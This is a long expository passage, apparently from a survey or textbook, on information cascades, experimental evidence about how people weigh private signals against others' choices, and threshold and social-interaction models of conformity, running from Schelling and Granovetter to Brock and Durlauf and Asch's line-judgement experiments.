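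Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, show that whether a population learns to choose correctly depends on preferences and information together. It eventually does so under a condition they call *excludability*: for any two options, a signal can make a person arbitrarily close to certain that the first is better than the second, whatever she believed before. With only two states, this condition amounts to unbounded signals, but with more states it can hold even if no signal ever identifies the true one.

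In one of their simulations, state 2 is true and each of three states has its own best option. At first no signal can persuade anyone to choose option 2, but people can find strong evidence against option 1 or option 3, so they switch between these two. The switching gradually makes state 2 more plausible, until someone chooses option 2 and the population eventually settles on it. Normally distributed signals are enough for learning whenever the advantage of one option over another changes sign at most once as the state rises. In Chen's example the sign changes twice, since buying is right, then wrong, then right again.

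Excludability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. If Chen's investors can also sell a small amount, which is best when the asset is overvalued, they learn the truth from any starting belief that gives each state some chance. Very high and very low signals now lead to different choices, so choices become informative again.

Chen also proves that with three states, the same signals and preferences can lead to the truth from one starting belief and to a wrong herd from another. This disproves a conjecture by Kartik and colleagues, which would have ruled this out when there are two options. With two states and finitely many options, the starting belief does not affect whether a wrong herd can form, provided it leaves both states possible.

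### Keeping private signals in use

If signals are bounded and tastes are alike, people keep learning only if something makes their choices depend on their signals. One method, described in the previous section, is to keep early choosers from seeing one another's choices. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, show when this helps. In their three-person example, signals are right 90 per cent of the time and ties always go to the same option. The third person, who sees both earlier choices, is right 97.2 per cent of the time if the second person cannot see the first one's choice, and 93.6 per cent if the second person can.

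Hiding choices withholds useful information when some signals are conclusive. A person who breaks a long run of identical choices reveals that she had very strong evidence, but only if she could see the run. Noguchi and colleagues compare arrangements in which an initial group chooses in isolation and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. The best size for the isolated group falls as conclusive signals become more likely and as ordinary signals become less accurate.

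Another method is to reward people for choosing the less popular option. In Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, people must pay for their signals. Each receives 1 for the right choice, minus k times the share of earlier people who chose the same option. A signal is worth most to someone who is indifferent, because it can change her choice either way. As the share choosing A grows, A becomes less attractive, and paying for a signal may become worthwhile again. With k = 1, a person who is 90 per cent sure of A becomes indifferent when 90 per cent of earlier people have chosen it. With k = 0.5, a person who is more than 75 per cent sure of A prefers it even if everyone before her chose it.

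For normal signals, Ivanik and Lukyanov prove that beliefs reach the truth exactly when k is at least 1 and weak signals are cheap enough. A fixed fee per signal prevents this. With even prior odds and a fee of 0.05, the whole queue buys at most a hundred signals on average, however long it is. Stronger rewards also make choices worse, even when beliefs are right. With k = 2, a quarter of people end up choosing the option everyone knows is worse.

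A few people who always follow their own signal can also help when a population ranks many items by comparing two at a time, a problem Haddadan and Gao (2026) consider in *Social Learning of Ranking*. Each pair develops its own cascade, which is right with the same probability as in the restaurant queue. With p = 0.7, the best of 101 items therefore wins about 84 of its 100 comparisons, while a middling item wins about half. An observer can find a short list of strong candidates even though many comparisons stay wrong permanently. However, the runner-up wins almost as often as the best item, so the comparisons do not reliably identify the best one. If a few people report only their own signals, as in the restaurant queue, the observer can narrow the list to a fixed number of items, however many there are to rank.

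All these models let each person choose once. In Luo and Wolitzky (2026), *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, each person gets one signal and then chooses repeatedly, and everyone sees the choices. People care only about being right, both now and in the future, so a person may accept a bad choice today if it leads others to reveal what they know. Suppose A looks so good at first that nobody would choose B on the strength of one signal. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses A forever. In another, a few people follow their signals anyway, because their choices may shift beliefs enough for everyone else's signals to start to matter. If there are enough people and they are patient enough, everyone does almost as well in this second equilibrium as if they had known the truth from the start.

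People can also fail to learn from one another even where following their own signals would be best in the short run and would reveal the truth. In one equilibrium, they do not act on their signals because doing so would delay the moment when others act on theirs. They then do hardly better than each would alone. The same signals, tastes and payoffs can therefore lead to almost complete learning or to almost none.

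## Whether people give their own signals the right weight

Most of the models so far assume that people combine their own signal with other people's choices as Bayes' rule requires. This is hard to check outside the laboratory, because an observer sees choices but not signals. In an experiment, the researcher hands out the signals and so can work out what each person should have chosen.

### Two urns and six students

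*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reported the first experiment to document cascades, and many later experiments follow its design. The experimenter picks one of two urns at random and doesn't say which. One urn contains two light balls and a dark one, and the other contains two dark balls and a light one. Six students take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and guessing which urn it came from. The others learn the guess but not the colour. Correct guesses earn money, and each group plays 15 rounds.

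This is the restaurant queue with p = 2/3. If the first two students both guess the mostly light urn, the third should do the same even if she has drawn a dark ball. Anderson and Holt concluded that students generally used information efficiently and followed others when it was rational. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out exceptions in the 2004 version of *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. Students went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5 per cent of the time when their ball agreed with it.

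With these urns, a student can also be right without using Bayes' rule, by counting the balls she has seen or can infer and going with the more common colour. Anderson and Holt ran other sessions with lopsided urns, where one ball in seven was dark in the first urn and two in seven in the second. A dark ball doubles the odds on the second urn, while a light ball raises the odds on the first by only a fifth. After three light balls and a dark one, the odds favour the second urn by 2 × (5/6)³, or about 1.16, to 1, although three of the four balls favour the first.

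Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, picked out the 79 decisions in these sessions on which counting and Bayes' rule disagree. Students agreed with Bayes' rule in 39 of them, about as many as expected by chance, and with their own signal in 52. In 21 of the 39, following one's own signal gave the same answer as Bayes' rule. A student could have matched Bayes' rule every time by checking whether the share of dark balls was closer to one seventh or two sevenths.

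Huck and Oechssler also set three such problems in a final exam, after a course that had covered Bayes' rule. Each of the 63 students answered one. The student read that A was right with probability 0.49, saw the choices of people who had all decided rationally, and received her own signal.

| Earlier choices | Accuracy of earlier signals | Student's own signal | Right answer | Students who gave it |
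|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | A (accuracy 0.9) | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 0.6 | B (accuracy 0.65) | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 0.6 | A (accuracy 0.65) | A | 16 of 21 |

Of the four choices of B, only the first gives the student any information, because the next three people were already in a cascade. Her own signal is slightly more accurate, so she should choose A. Most students did, but only three of the 21 could explain why. Across all three problems, 45 answers matched the student's own signal and 29 matched Bayes' rule.

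The problems are close calls, though, so a student who counted her own signal as one and a quarter signals would have got the first two wrong. The exam is good evidence that few students could do the calculation, but it can't distinguish a slight bias from a large one.

### Thirteen experiments together

If earlier people make mistakes, their choices deserve less weight than the theory gives them, and someone who sticks to her own signal may be right to do so. Measuring the bias therefore requires many decisions and a way to tell which choice would actually have paid. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments, grouped people who had seen the same choices and had the same signal, and counted how often that signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, they should have gone against it, but in most such cases they didn't. The average person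 went against her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, when anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated the analysis with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95 per cent of the data were the same as in the original analysis, but they changed the method for calculating which choices would have paid more.

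Their objection is that small samples can mislead by chance. Suppose that eleven people choose first in their queues, each with a signal that is right two times in three. They have seen nobody else's choice, so they should all follow their signals. But about one time in eight, fewer than half of the eleven signals are right. Weizsäcker's count then implies that these people should have gone against their signals and that their sensible choices were mistakes. This happened to first choosers in four of the experimental treatments.

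The experimenters had told participants how accurate their signals were, so Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the announced accuracy and the announced chance of each state, and took only people's choice frequencies from the data. To show how much this matters, they simulated players who understood the evidence correctly but sometimes chose at random. They calculated how often these players chose correctly in situations where following others was the better choice. The result was 61 per cent with Weizsäcker's method and 88 per cent with the true accuracies.

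For real participants, the correction roughly halves the bias. They were equally likely to follow or go against their own signal once the probability that it was wrong reached 0.61 (odds of about 1.6 to 1), not 0.68 (about 2.1 to 1) as Weizsäcker had estimated. They followed others 60 per cent of the time, instead of 44 per cent, when that was the better choice, and followed their own signal 92 per cent of the time when it was the better guide.

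Participants also earned 87 per cent of the attainable payoff when they should have followed others, and 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signal. The 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who tosses a coin already earns 77 per cent of the maximum if following others is right 65 per cent of the time. Still, most mistakes reduced the payoff only slightly, because people erred mainly when the two options were nearly equally good.

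A bias remains after the correction, but it may depend on the experiment. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment and found that people followed their own signal hardly more often than they should have.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that people often give others' information too little weight. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which people did this, against four in which they gave it too much weight. In one kind, people estimate a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest, see a stranger's estimate and may revise their own. Unless one of them is clearly better informed, they should move halfway towards the stranger's estimate. In all 40 experiments of this kind, people moved less than halfway in at least one condition,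 usually the baseline. Morin and colleagues consider urn experiments the hardest to interpret, because the right choice depends on how well earlier participants chose.

### Random error and cascades that correct themselves

People who choose partly at random will sometimes go against a crowd for no good reason. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and everyone allows for such mistakes when interpreting others' choices. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A person who believes A is better with probability π then chooses A with probability

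1 / {1 + exp[-β(2π - 1)]},

where β is the sensitivity of choice to payoff. If β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better bet. With β = 6.12, which Goeree and colleagues estimated from their own experiment, a person who is 60 per cent sure of A chooses it 77 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent sure, she chooses it about 98 per cent of the time.

No true cascade can occur in this model, because a person's signal always affects how likely she is to choose each option. Someone who goes against a long run of identical choices probably has a contrary signal, because the signal makes going against the run a smaller mistake, or no mistake. Choices therefore always carry some information, and the social belief converges to the truth.

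To test this, Goeree and colleagues (2007) needed longer queues than Anderson and Holt's, where at most four people could break a cascade. According to the 2004 version, they ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people with p = 5/9 or p = 6/9. In theory, a cascade should start once one option leads by two and last to the end. Only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 and 8 of 116 sequences of 40 contained a run that lasted to the end. With p = 5/9 and 40 people, sequences averaged 7.5 runs, each lasting about two choices. Stronger signals made runs much more durable. In an extra session with p = 3/4, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 contained a run that lasted to the end.

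People who broke a run had a contrary signal 84 per cent of the time. As the model predicts, broken runs were more likely to reverse if they had been on the wrong option. The next run was on the right option more than 21 per cent of the time after a wrong run broke, but on the wrong option less than 6 per cent of the time after a right run broke. Most broken runs of either kind started again on the same side.

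Random error alone would split people equally between the options when their evidence was evenly balanced, but 85 per cent of them followed their own signal. Goeree and colleagues therefore let people count their own signal as w signals, so that it multiplies the odds by [p/(1 - p)]^w. They estimated w at 2.46. With p = 2/3, a person's own signal then multiplies the odds by about 5.5 instead of 2. Two earlier choices multiply the odds by at most 4, so the third person usually still follows her own signal.

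### Overconfidence or distrust

People may overweight their own signal because they are overconfident about it or because they distrust the reasoning behind others' choices. These two causes are hard to distinguish in a simple queue, because a person who doubles the weight of her own signal makes the same choices as one who halves the weight of everyone else's.

Goeree and colleagues compared several models of their data. In one, people misjudge how often others make random errors. In another, people differ in how deeply they reason. Some choose at random, and the rest believe everyone else reasons less deeply than they do.

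| What the model includes besides random error | Estimated weight of own signal (w) | Log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 (assumed) | -3,650 |
| Misjudging others' errors | 1 (assumed) | -3,636 |
| Different depths of reasoning | 1 (assumed) | -3,486 |
| Extra weight on own signal | 2.46 | -3,466 |
| Extra weight and misjudging others' errors | 2.59 | -3,462 |
| Extra weight and different depths of reasoning | 1.81 | -3,411 |

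Differences in how deeply people reason explain their choices almost as well as extra weight on their own signals does, while misjudgement of others' errors adds little to the explanation. When the model includes both differences in depth and extra weight, the estimated weight falls from 2.46 to 1.81. People who think others reason less deeply discount others' choices, so some of what looks like overconfidence may be a low opinion of other people's reasoning.

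In several of the tasks Morin and colleagues reviewed, people responded almost optimally to evidence from their own experience but neglected equally useful evidence from others. This is another reason to take distrust seriously, because a general difficulty with revising beliefs would have affected responses to both kinds of evidence. Discounting strangers' evidence might be reasonable if people had grounds to think the strangers less competent, but participants in these experiments usually had none.

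Overweighting may also depend on whether a person's private signal conflicts with what they have learned from others. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by De Filippis and co-authors (2022) in which people overweighted their own signal only when there was such a conflict. A fixed overconfidence in their own signal would have led them to overweight it when the two agreed as well.

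### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give others' choices too much weight. In Eyster and Rabin's model, naive people do this by treating every earlier choice as independent evidence, a mistake called *redundancy neglect*.

A choice between two options shows little about how someone weighed each earlier choice. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) therefore had people state, one after another, their beliefs about the value of a good. Each person saw a private signal and all the earlier statements.

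The two biases lead to different patterns in such a queue. A rational fourth person gives each of the four signals the same weight, since the third person's statement already includes the first three. Under redundancy neglect, everyone treats each earlier statement as if it reflected only the speaker's own signal. The fourth person then adds up statements that repeat earlier signals, so she counts the first signal four times, the second twice, and the third and her own once each. An overconfident person instead gives every earlier signal less weight than her own. Angrisani and colleagues found that people's statements fitted overconfidence and not redundancy neglect.

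Other experiments did find redundancy neglect. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2021), people guessed in turn after seeing a private signal and some of the earlier guesses. Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy twice as much when people saw few earlier guesses as when they saw many. Models in which people ignore the overlap between guesses predict this difference, which is hard to explain with rational models.

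The difference may arise because people see a stated probability of 0.93 as a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, but a bare guess as just one more vote. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differ in other ways.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) made the overlap much larger by having four people move at once. Suppose signals are numbers and each person reports the total of all the signals she can infer. The first four report their own signals, which add up to S. Each of the next four adds S to her own signal, so their reports contain S four times. To recover the total of the first eight signals, a ninth person should add up the second group's reports and subtract S three times, which means moving away from what the first group reported. According to Agranov and colleagues, people in the experiment rarely did this, and on average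 would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

### When copying helps although it adds no evidence

Agranov and colleagues studied a case in which others' choices give a rational person no new evidence. Groups of eight tried to guess whether an urn contained six red balls and four green or the reverse. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each person received a new signal after every guess. In one version everyone saw everyone's signals, and in another they also saw one another's past guesses. Each subject played ten games and earned $20 if a randomly selected guess was right and $5 if it was wrong. The full study, including versions with less information and smaller groups, had 606 subjects.

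People who could see others' guesses were correct about 5 per cent more often, and agreed with one another more. If they neglected redundancy, seeing the guesses should have made them do worse. The benefit was clearest when the numbers of red and green signals were close. People then chose the colour with more signals 79 per cent of the time if they could see guesses, and 73 per cent if they couldn't. When one colour was well ahead, they paid little attention to what others had guessed.

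Copying helps here because people make mistakes in using the signals. If seven people each read a close tally correctly 73 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 91 per cent of the time, so someone unsure of her own reading does well to follow it. Subjects who relied more on others' guesses when the tally was close did better in the game. This also held among subjects who scored well on a short IQ test. The half of them who relied more on others' guesses identified the urn correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the other half.

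The comparison is limited because the version without guesses had only three sessions, all online, while four of the eight sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. But online and laboratory groups that saw guesses behaved very similarly, so the setting probably doesn't explain the difference. An earlier experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no such benefit in groups of two, where there is no majority to copy.

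Agranov and colleagues also tested groups in which people saw others' guesses but only their own signals. These people were right more often in round 13 than people working alone were in round 20. Larger groups did better when all signals were public, but here groups of eight did no better than groups of four. If people can see others' guesses but not their signals, and partly copy those guesses, adding people brings in little new evidence.

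### Too little and too much

People tend to follow others too little when a few fairly independent choices narrowly outweigh their own signal. They usually lose little by this. For example, someone whose signal has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong will be right 45 per cent of the time if she follows it and 55 per cent if she goes against it. People tend to follow others too much when many choices are based on little independent evidence, or when their own signal is much more accurate than other people's.

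The same person can give too much weight to both her own signal and the crowd. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment on excessive herding, the subject's own signal was worth 6 to 1 and should always have outweighed the crowd. Someone who counted every guess as a separate signal worth 2 to 1 would have given in to a lead of three, because she would have valued it at 8 to 1. On average, subjects held out until the lead was four. They behaved roughly as if they gave their own signal somewhat too much weight but also counted the same evidence in the crowd several times. Trusting one's own signal too much therefore protects against following a small crowd but not a large one.

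A choice that is a mistake for one person can still help those who come later. Goeree and colleagues found that people with wrong signals chose correctly more often the later they came in the sequence. Earlier people had kept acting on their own signals after they should, in theory, have stopped, which gave later people new evidence.

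## Conformity as a preference and the existence of several majorities

A person may follow a majority even when she has nothing to learn from it, because the benefit of a choice can depend on how many others make it. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with professional ice hockey players, who would not wear helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. He already knew helmets were safer, so better evidence would not have changed his choice.

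Schelling compares the payoffs of two options as the number of people choosing each one changes. In one of his examples, people may want to carry a weapon if everyone else does, but not otherwise. Suppose going unarmed is worth 4x and carrying a weapon is worth 2 + x, where x is the share of other people who are unarmed. If everyone is armed, each person gets 2 and would get 0 by disarming alone. If everyone is unarmed, each gets 4 and would get 3 by carrying a weapon. Both patterns are equilibria because nobody gains by switching alone, although everyone prefers the one in which all are unarmed.

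People can escape this outcome by disarming together. Once more than half the population has disarmed, the unarmed get more than the payoff of 2 they started with. Until two thirds have disarmed, each of them would still gain by picking up a weapon again, so they need some way to hold one another to the agreement. Past that point, going unarmed is the better choice for everyone, and the rest disarm without pressure.

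### Thresholds

Schelling gives everyone the same payoffs, but Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, lets people differ. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before she does. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join. A few people would riot alone, so their threshold is 0, while others would join only a large crowd.

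Granovetter describes 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so only one person riots. Although the two crowds differ by only one person, Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens.

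In general, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r(t) is rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Large jumps do not require such a carefully arranged crowd. If thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation increases to 12.2. Just beyond that value, it jumps to nearly 100. The average person is no keener to riot, but there are now enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going.

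Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

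### The equation for the average choice

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, start from payoffs instead of thresholds. A person who makes choice c, which is +1 for A and -1 for B, receives

hc + Jcm + e(c).

The private incentive h is the same for everyone and favours A if it is positive. J is the strength of conformity and m is the average choice a person expects, so Jcm is positive when she sides with the expected majority and grows with its size. The last term, e(c), is noise that represents personal reasons, which vary independently from person to person and which nobody else can see.

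Choosing A instead of B gains her 2h + 2Jm, plus the difference between the two noise terms. Brock and Durlauf assume that this difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The probability that she chooses A is then

1 / {1 + exp[-2β(h + Jm)]}.

As in the quantal response model, β is the sensitivity of choice to payoff. It is large when the noise is small. The average choice is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which simplifies to

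m = tanh[β(h + Jm)].

The function tanh(x) = (eˣ - e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from -1 to +1 and has slope 1 at x = 0. The average m appears on both sides because people respond to an average that their own choices produce. At an equilibrium, people who respond to an average of m make choices that average m. In this *mean-field* model, each person responds only to the population's average choice, and the population is too large for her to affect that average.

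It is also a threshold model, because each person has a value of m at which she would switch from B to A. The S-shaped curve reflects how these values are distributed. If people respond to the previous period's average, the population follows the same kind of rule as Granovetter's crowd.

### Why βJ = 1 is the critical value

If h = 0, neither option has a shared advantage, and an even split, m = 0, is always an equilibrium. To see whether it lasts, suppose chance moves the average to 0.01. Because tanh has slope 1 at zero, people respond with an average of about βJ × 0.01. If βJ = 0.8, the imbalance shrinks to 0.008, then 0.0064, and disappears. If βJ = 2, it doubles to 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps growing until the tanh curve flattens.

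With β = 2 and J = 1, the average rises through roughly 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.92 before settling near 0.96, where 98 per cent choose A. A small initial imbalance towards B leads to -0.96 instead. When βJ is above 1, there are two stable majorities, with an unstable even split between them. At or below 1, the even split is the only equilibrium. Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is exactly at the critical value because each new rioter brings in one more, which is why one missing person can stop the riot.

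Conformity amplifies private incentives even below the critical value. With β = 2, h = 0.1 and no conformity, 60 per cent choose A. Raising J to 0.4 increases this share to 79 per cent, although there is still only one equilibrium.

### Sudden shifts and hysteresis

If everyone has a private incentive to choose A, and β = 2 and J = 1 as before, the equation gives the following shares.

| Private incentive for A (h) | Share choosing A when most choose B | Share choosing A above which the population tips to A | Share choosing A when most choose A |
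|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.26 | 12% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.27 | no such equilibrium | none needed | 99% |

At h = 0.2, 69 per cent of people would choose A if they ignored one another. If most people already choose B, however, 94 per cent of the population will keep choosing B. The majority for B disappears when the S-shaped curve just touches the line where the average choice people respond to equals the average that results. At that point the curve's slope, βJ(1 - m²), equals 1, so m = -√(1 - 1/βJ), or about -0.71. Putting this value into the equation gives h ≈ 0.27.

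As h rises from 0 to 0.26, the share choosing A grows by only ten percentage points, to 12 per cent. A further rise of 0.01 takes it to 99 per cent, so this large shift has no comparably large cause.

If h returns to 0.2, or even to 0, nearly everyone still chooses A, and h has to fall below about -0.27 before B can regain the majority. This dependence of the present state on past conditions is called *hysteresis*. Two towns with identical incentives can therefore have opposite majorities because their histories differ. Brock and Durlauf suggest that their model can help explain large differences in behaviour between groups, though differences in private incentives can also produce them.

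In an information cascade, one mediocre review can make people act on their private signals again, however many have already joined. When conformity is a preference, news that raises h from 0 to 0.2 barely affects a settled majority for B, but the same increase could overturn that majority if h started at 0.1.

### Held at the worse majority

With h = 0.2, the average person is better off when most people choose A. Her expected payoff, counting the private incentive, the benefit of agreement and the noise, is about 0.48 higher than under a majority for B. Just over a quarter of people have personal reasons for B strong enough that they still prefer a majority for B. Everyone else would gain if the majority switched to A, but nobody can bring that about alone.

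Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created such traps in the laboratory. They gradually changed participants' preferences, so that each had to weigh the benefit of leaving an old norm against the cost of not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the experimental societies. When participants could set the cost of nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. Participants who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and more averse to conformity.

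It is harder to say whether people conform too little or too much. In Brock and Durlauf's payoffs, a person who joins the majority also makes its other members slightly better off, but she has no reason to consider this benefit. A planner who considered it would choose m to satisfy m = tanh[β(h + 2Jm)], as if the preference for conformity were twice as strong.

The benefit of agreement, Jcm, can be replaced with a penalty for distance from the average, -(J/2)(c - m)², without changing anyone's choices, because the two expressions differ only by an amount that does not depend on c. But the planner's equation then becomes the same as everyone else's, so the only remaining problem is that a population may be at the worse equilibrium. In the example, the average gain from moving to the better one falls from 0.48 to 0.38. Volpe (2026) warns in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*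 that welfare conclusions depend on such details even when behaviour does not. Judging how a majority affects welfare therefore requires knowing why people want to agree.

### Conformity for the sake of esteem

Brock and Durlauf assume that people wish to agree, whereas Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, derives conformity from a concern for status. People differ in their private tastes, and others esteem them for those tastes rather than for their actions. Since tastes can't be observed, people infer them from actions.

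A two-choice example shows how this can penalize dissent. Suppose everyone in an office would rather leave at five than stay late, and each person's gain from leaving, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Colleagues think less of people who like leisure, so anyone whose t was known would lose st² in esteem, where s measures how much esteem matters. But colleagues see only who leaves, so each person instead loses the average of st² among those who made the same choice. If everyone with t above some cutoff k leaves, those who leave lose s(1 + k)/3 more esteem than those who stay.

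This cost doubles from s/3 to 2s/3 as leaving at five goes from nearly universal to very rare, because the last people to keep leaving are those who like leisure most. Each person therefore has more reason to stay when more of the others do, even though nobody in the office values agreement. Half the office stays late when s = 1, and everybody does when s = 1.5.

Staying late then makes each person worse off by 0.5 on average and brings the group no benefit. Total esteem is the same as if everyone left at five, because colleagues learn nothing about anyone's tastes in either case. Welfare in this unanimous office is therefore quite different from welfare in a population whose members enjoy agreeing.

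In Bernheim's own model, people choose from a continuous range of actions, and moderate tastes earn the most esteem. People with somewhat unusual tastes move towards the middle to look more moderate. Observers allow for this, so anyone slightly off-centre seems more unusual than her action alone would suggest, and she has to move even closer to the middle. If people care enough about esteem, many with different tastes end up choosing exactly the same action. Even a small departure from it then loses a person considerable esteem, because observers no longer group her with the apparent moderates. People with extreme tastes may still refuse to conform. If people care little about esteem, no common standard forms.

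The theory also helps explain why hockey players might welcome a rule requiring helmets, even though each of them could choose to wear one without it. Schelling notes that a player who wears a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a compulsory batting helmet. When everyone has to wear a helmet, people can't judge a player's courage by whether he wears one.

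People may conform because other people's choices change what they like, as well as because they want esteem. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley tested explanations based on beliefs, including inferences about other people's tastes, against explanations based on changing preferences. The two kinds of explanation predict different paths as a group converges on a common choice. The experiments suggest that economists have focused too narrowly on beliefs.

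### Friends instead of the whole population

Few people observe, or care about, the average choice of a whole population. In Granovetter's threshold model with friendships, a friend counts twice as much as a stranger. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 strangers. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins. Friendships can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result under most of the friendship patterns was a single rioter instead of 100.

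Friendships also allow opposite majorities to exist side by side. Suppose there are two equally large groups with β = 2, J = 1 and h = 0, and each person gives 90 per cent of the weight to her own group's average and 10 per cent to the other's. In one stable equilibrium, about 95 per cent of one group choose A and about 95 per cent of the other choose B, although nobody has a lasting preference for either option. The overall average is 0. If the weight on the other group rises above about 19 per cent, this division becomes unstable, and most people in both groups end up choosing the same option.

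Volpe allows any number of groups, each with its own response to every other. If influence runs only one way, as from managers to staff, there is just one equilibrium, however strong the influence, so several majorities require feedback. The simpler model remains a reasonable starting point where nobody knows who influences whom, and *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) cautions against emphasizing networks without evidence that they matter.

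Influence can also be negative. If one group wants to copy a second group, the second wants to differ from the first, and both preferences are strong enough, neither group ever settles. In one of Volpe's examples, two groups would each benefit from a vaccine, but each wants to differ from the other. If this preference is strong enough, there are two stable outcomes, one in which most of the first group is vaccinated and one in which most of the second is. Every attempt to raise uptake in one group then lowers it in the other.

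### Beliefs, noise and unequal pressure

The equation also assumes that people correctly predict the average choice. They don't need to calculate it, since responding repeatedly to the last average they saw can lead them to the same equilibrium. Volpe adds that people may be responding to what is typical of a group rather than tracking each member. A lasting misperception is more serious, because if everyone overestimates m by b, the effect is the same as raising h by Jb. In the example with h = 0, a majority for B would collapse if people overestimated the share choosing A by more than about 13 percentage points. Underestimating support for A can likewise preserve a majority for B that correct beliefs would end. People in this model also don't consider how their choices today will affect others later, unlike the players in a later section.

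The logistic distribution is mainly a convenience, since Volpe's results hold for any smooth noise symmetric about zero. The critical strength of conformity depends on how many people are close to indifferent, because only they respond to a small change in the average. If the difference between the noise terms has a standard deviation of 1, the critical value of J is about 0.55 for logistic noise and 0.63 for normal noise. The shape of the distribution matters more if personal reasons fall into distinct clusters, since there can then be more than two stable averages. A later section adds one example of such clusters to the equation, lasting types that favour opposite options.

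Finally, a single J makes the pressure to conform equally strong in both directions. Smoking among classmates who mostly don't smoke would then be as uncomfortable as not smoking among classmates who mostly do. Lambotte (2025), in *Heterogeneity in peer effects for binary outcomes*, considers this unrealistic, because smokers may care less than non-smokers about being in the minority. Using data on friendships among American secondary school students, he finds that assuming equal pressure gives misleading estimates of how friends affect smoking. Unequal pressure also changes which majority is likely to form. Students who feel less pressure as smokers than as non-smokers will lean towards smoking even when the class is evenly divided and smoking has no private advantage.

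## How strong the pull of the majority is

The forecasts in the previous section depend on how sharply people respond to a majority. With no private incentive either way, a small majority dies out if βJ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Psychologists began measuring this response long before economists wrote the equation, and most used the same task.

### One person against a unanimous group

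Asch seated a group of students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were following his instructions, and on 12 of the 18 trials they agreed on a wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student who didn't know this sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else first. Asch (1956) reports in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority made mistakes on 36.8 per cent of these trials, compared with 0.7 per cent for 37 students who judged the lines on their own.

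Few of the 123 students were close to this average. Twenty-nine never gave a wrong answer, and six gave one every time. The 35 who erred on eight or more trials made about three fifths of all the errors. When Asch gave another 19 students 36 such trials instead of 12, the error rate was still about 38 per cent, and most students behaved much the same throughout.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes what students told Asch afterwards. Some of those who gave in had decided that the majority must be right, some did not want to spoil his results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some of those who held out also came to believe that the majority was right, but thought it their duty to report what they saw.

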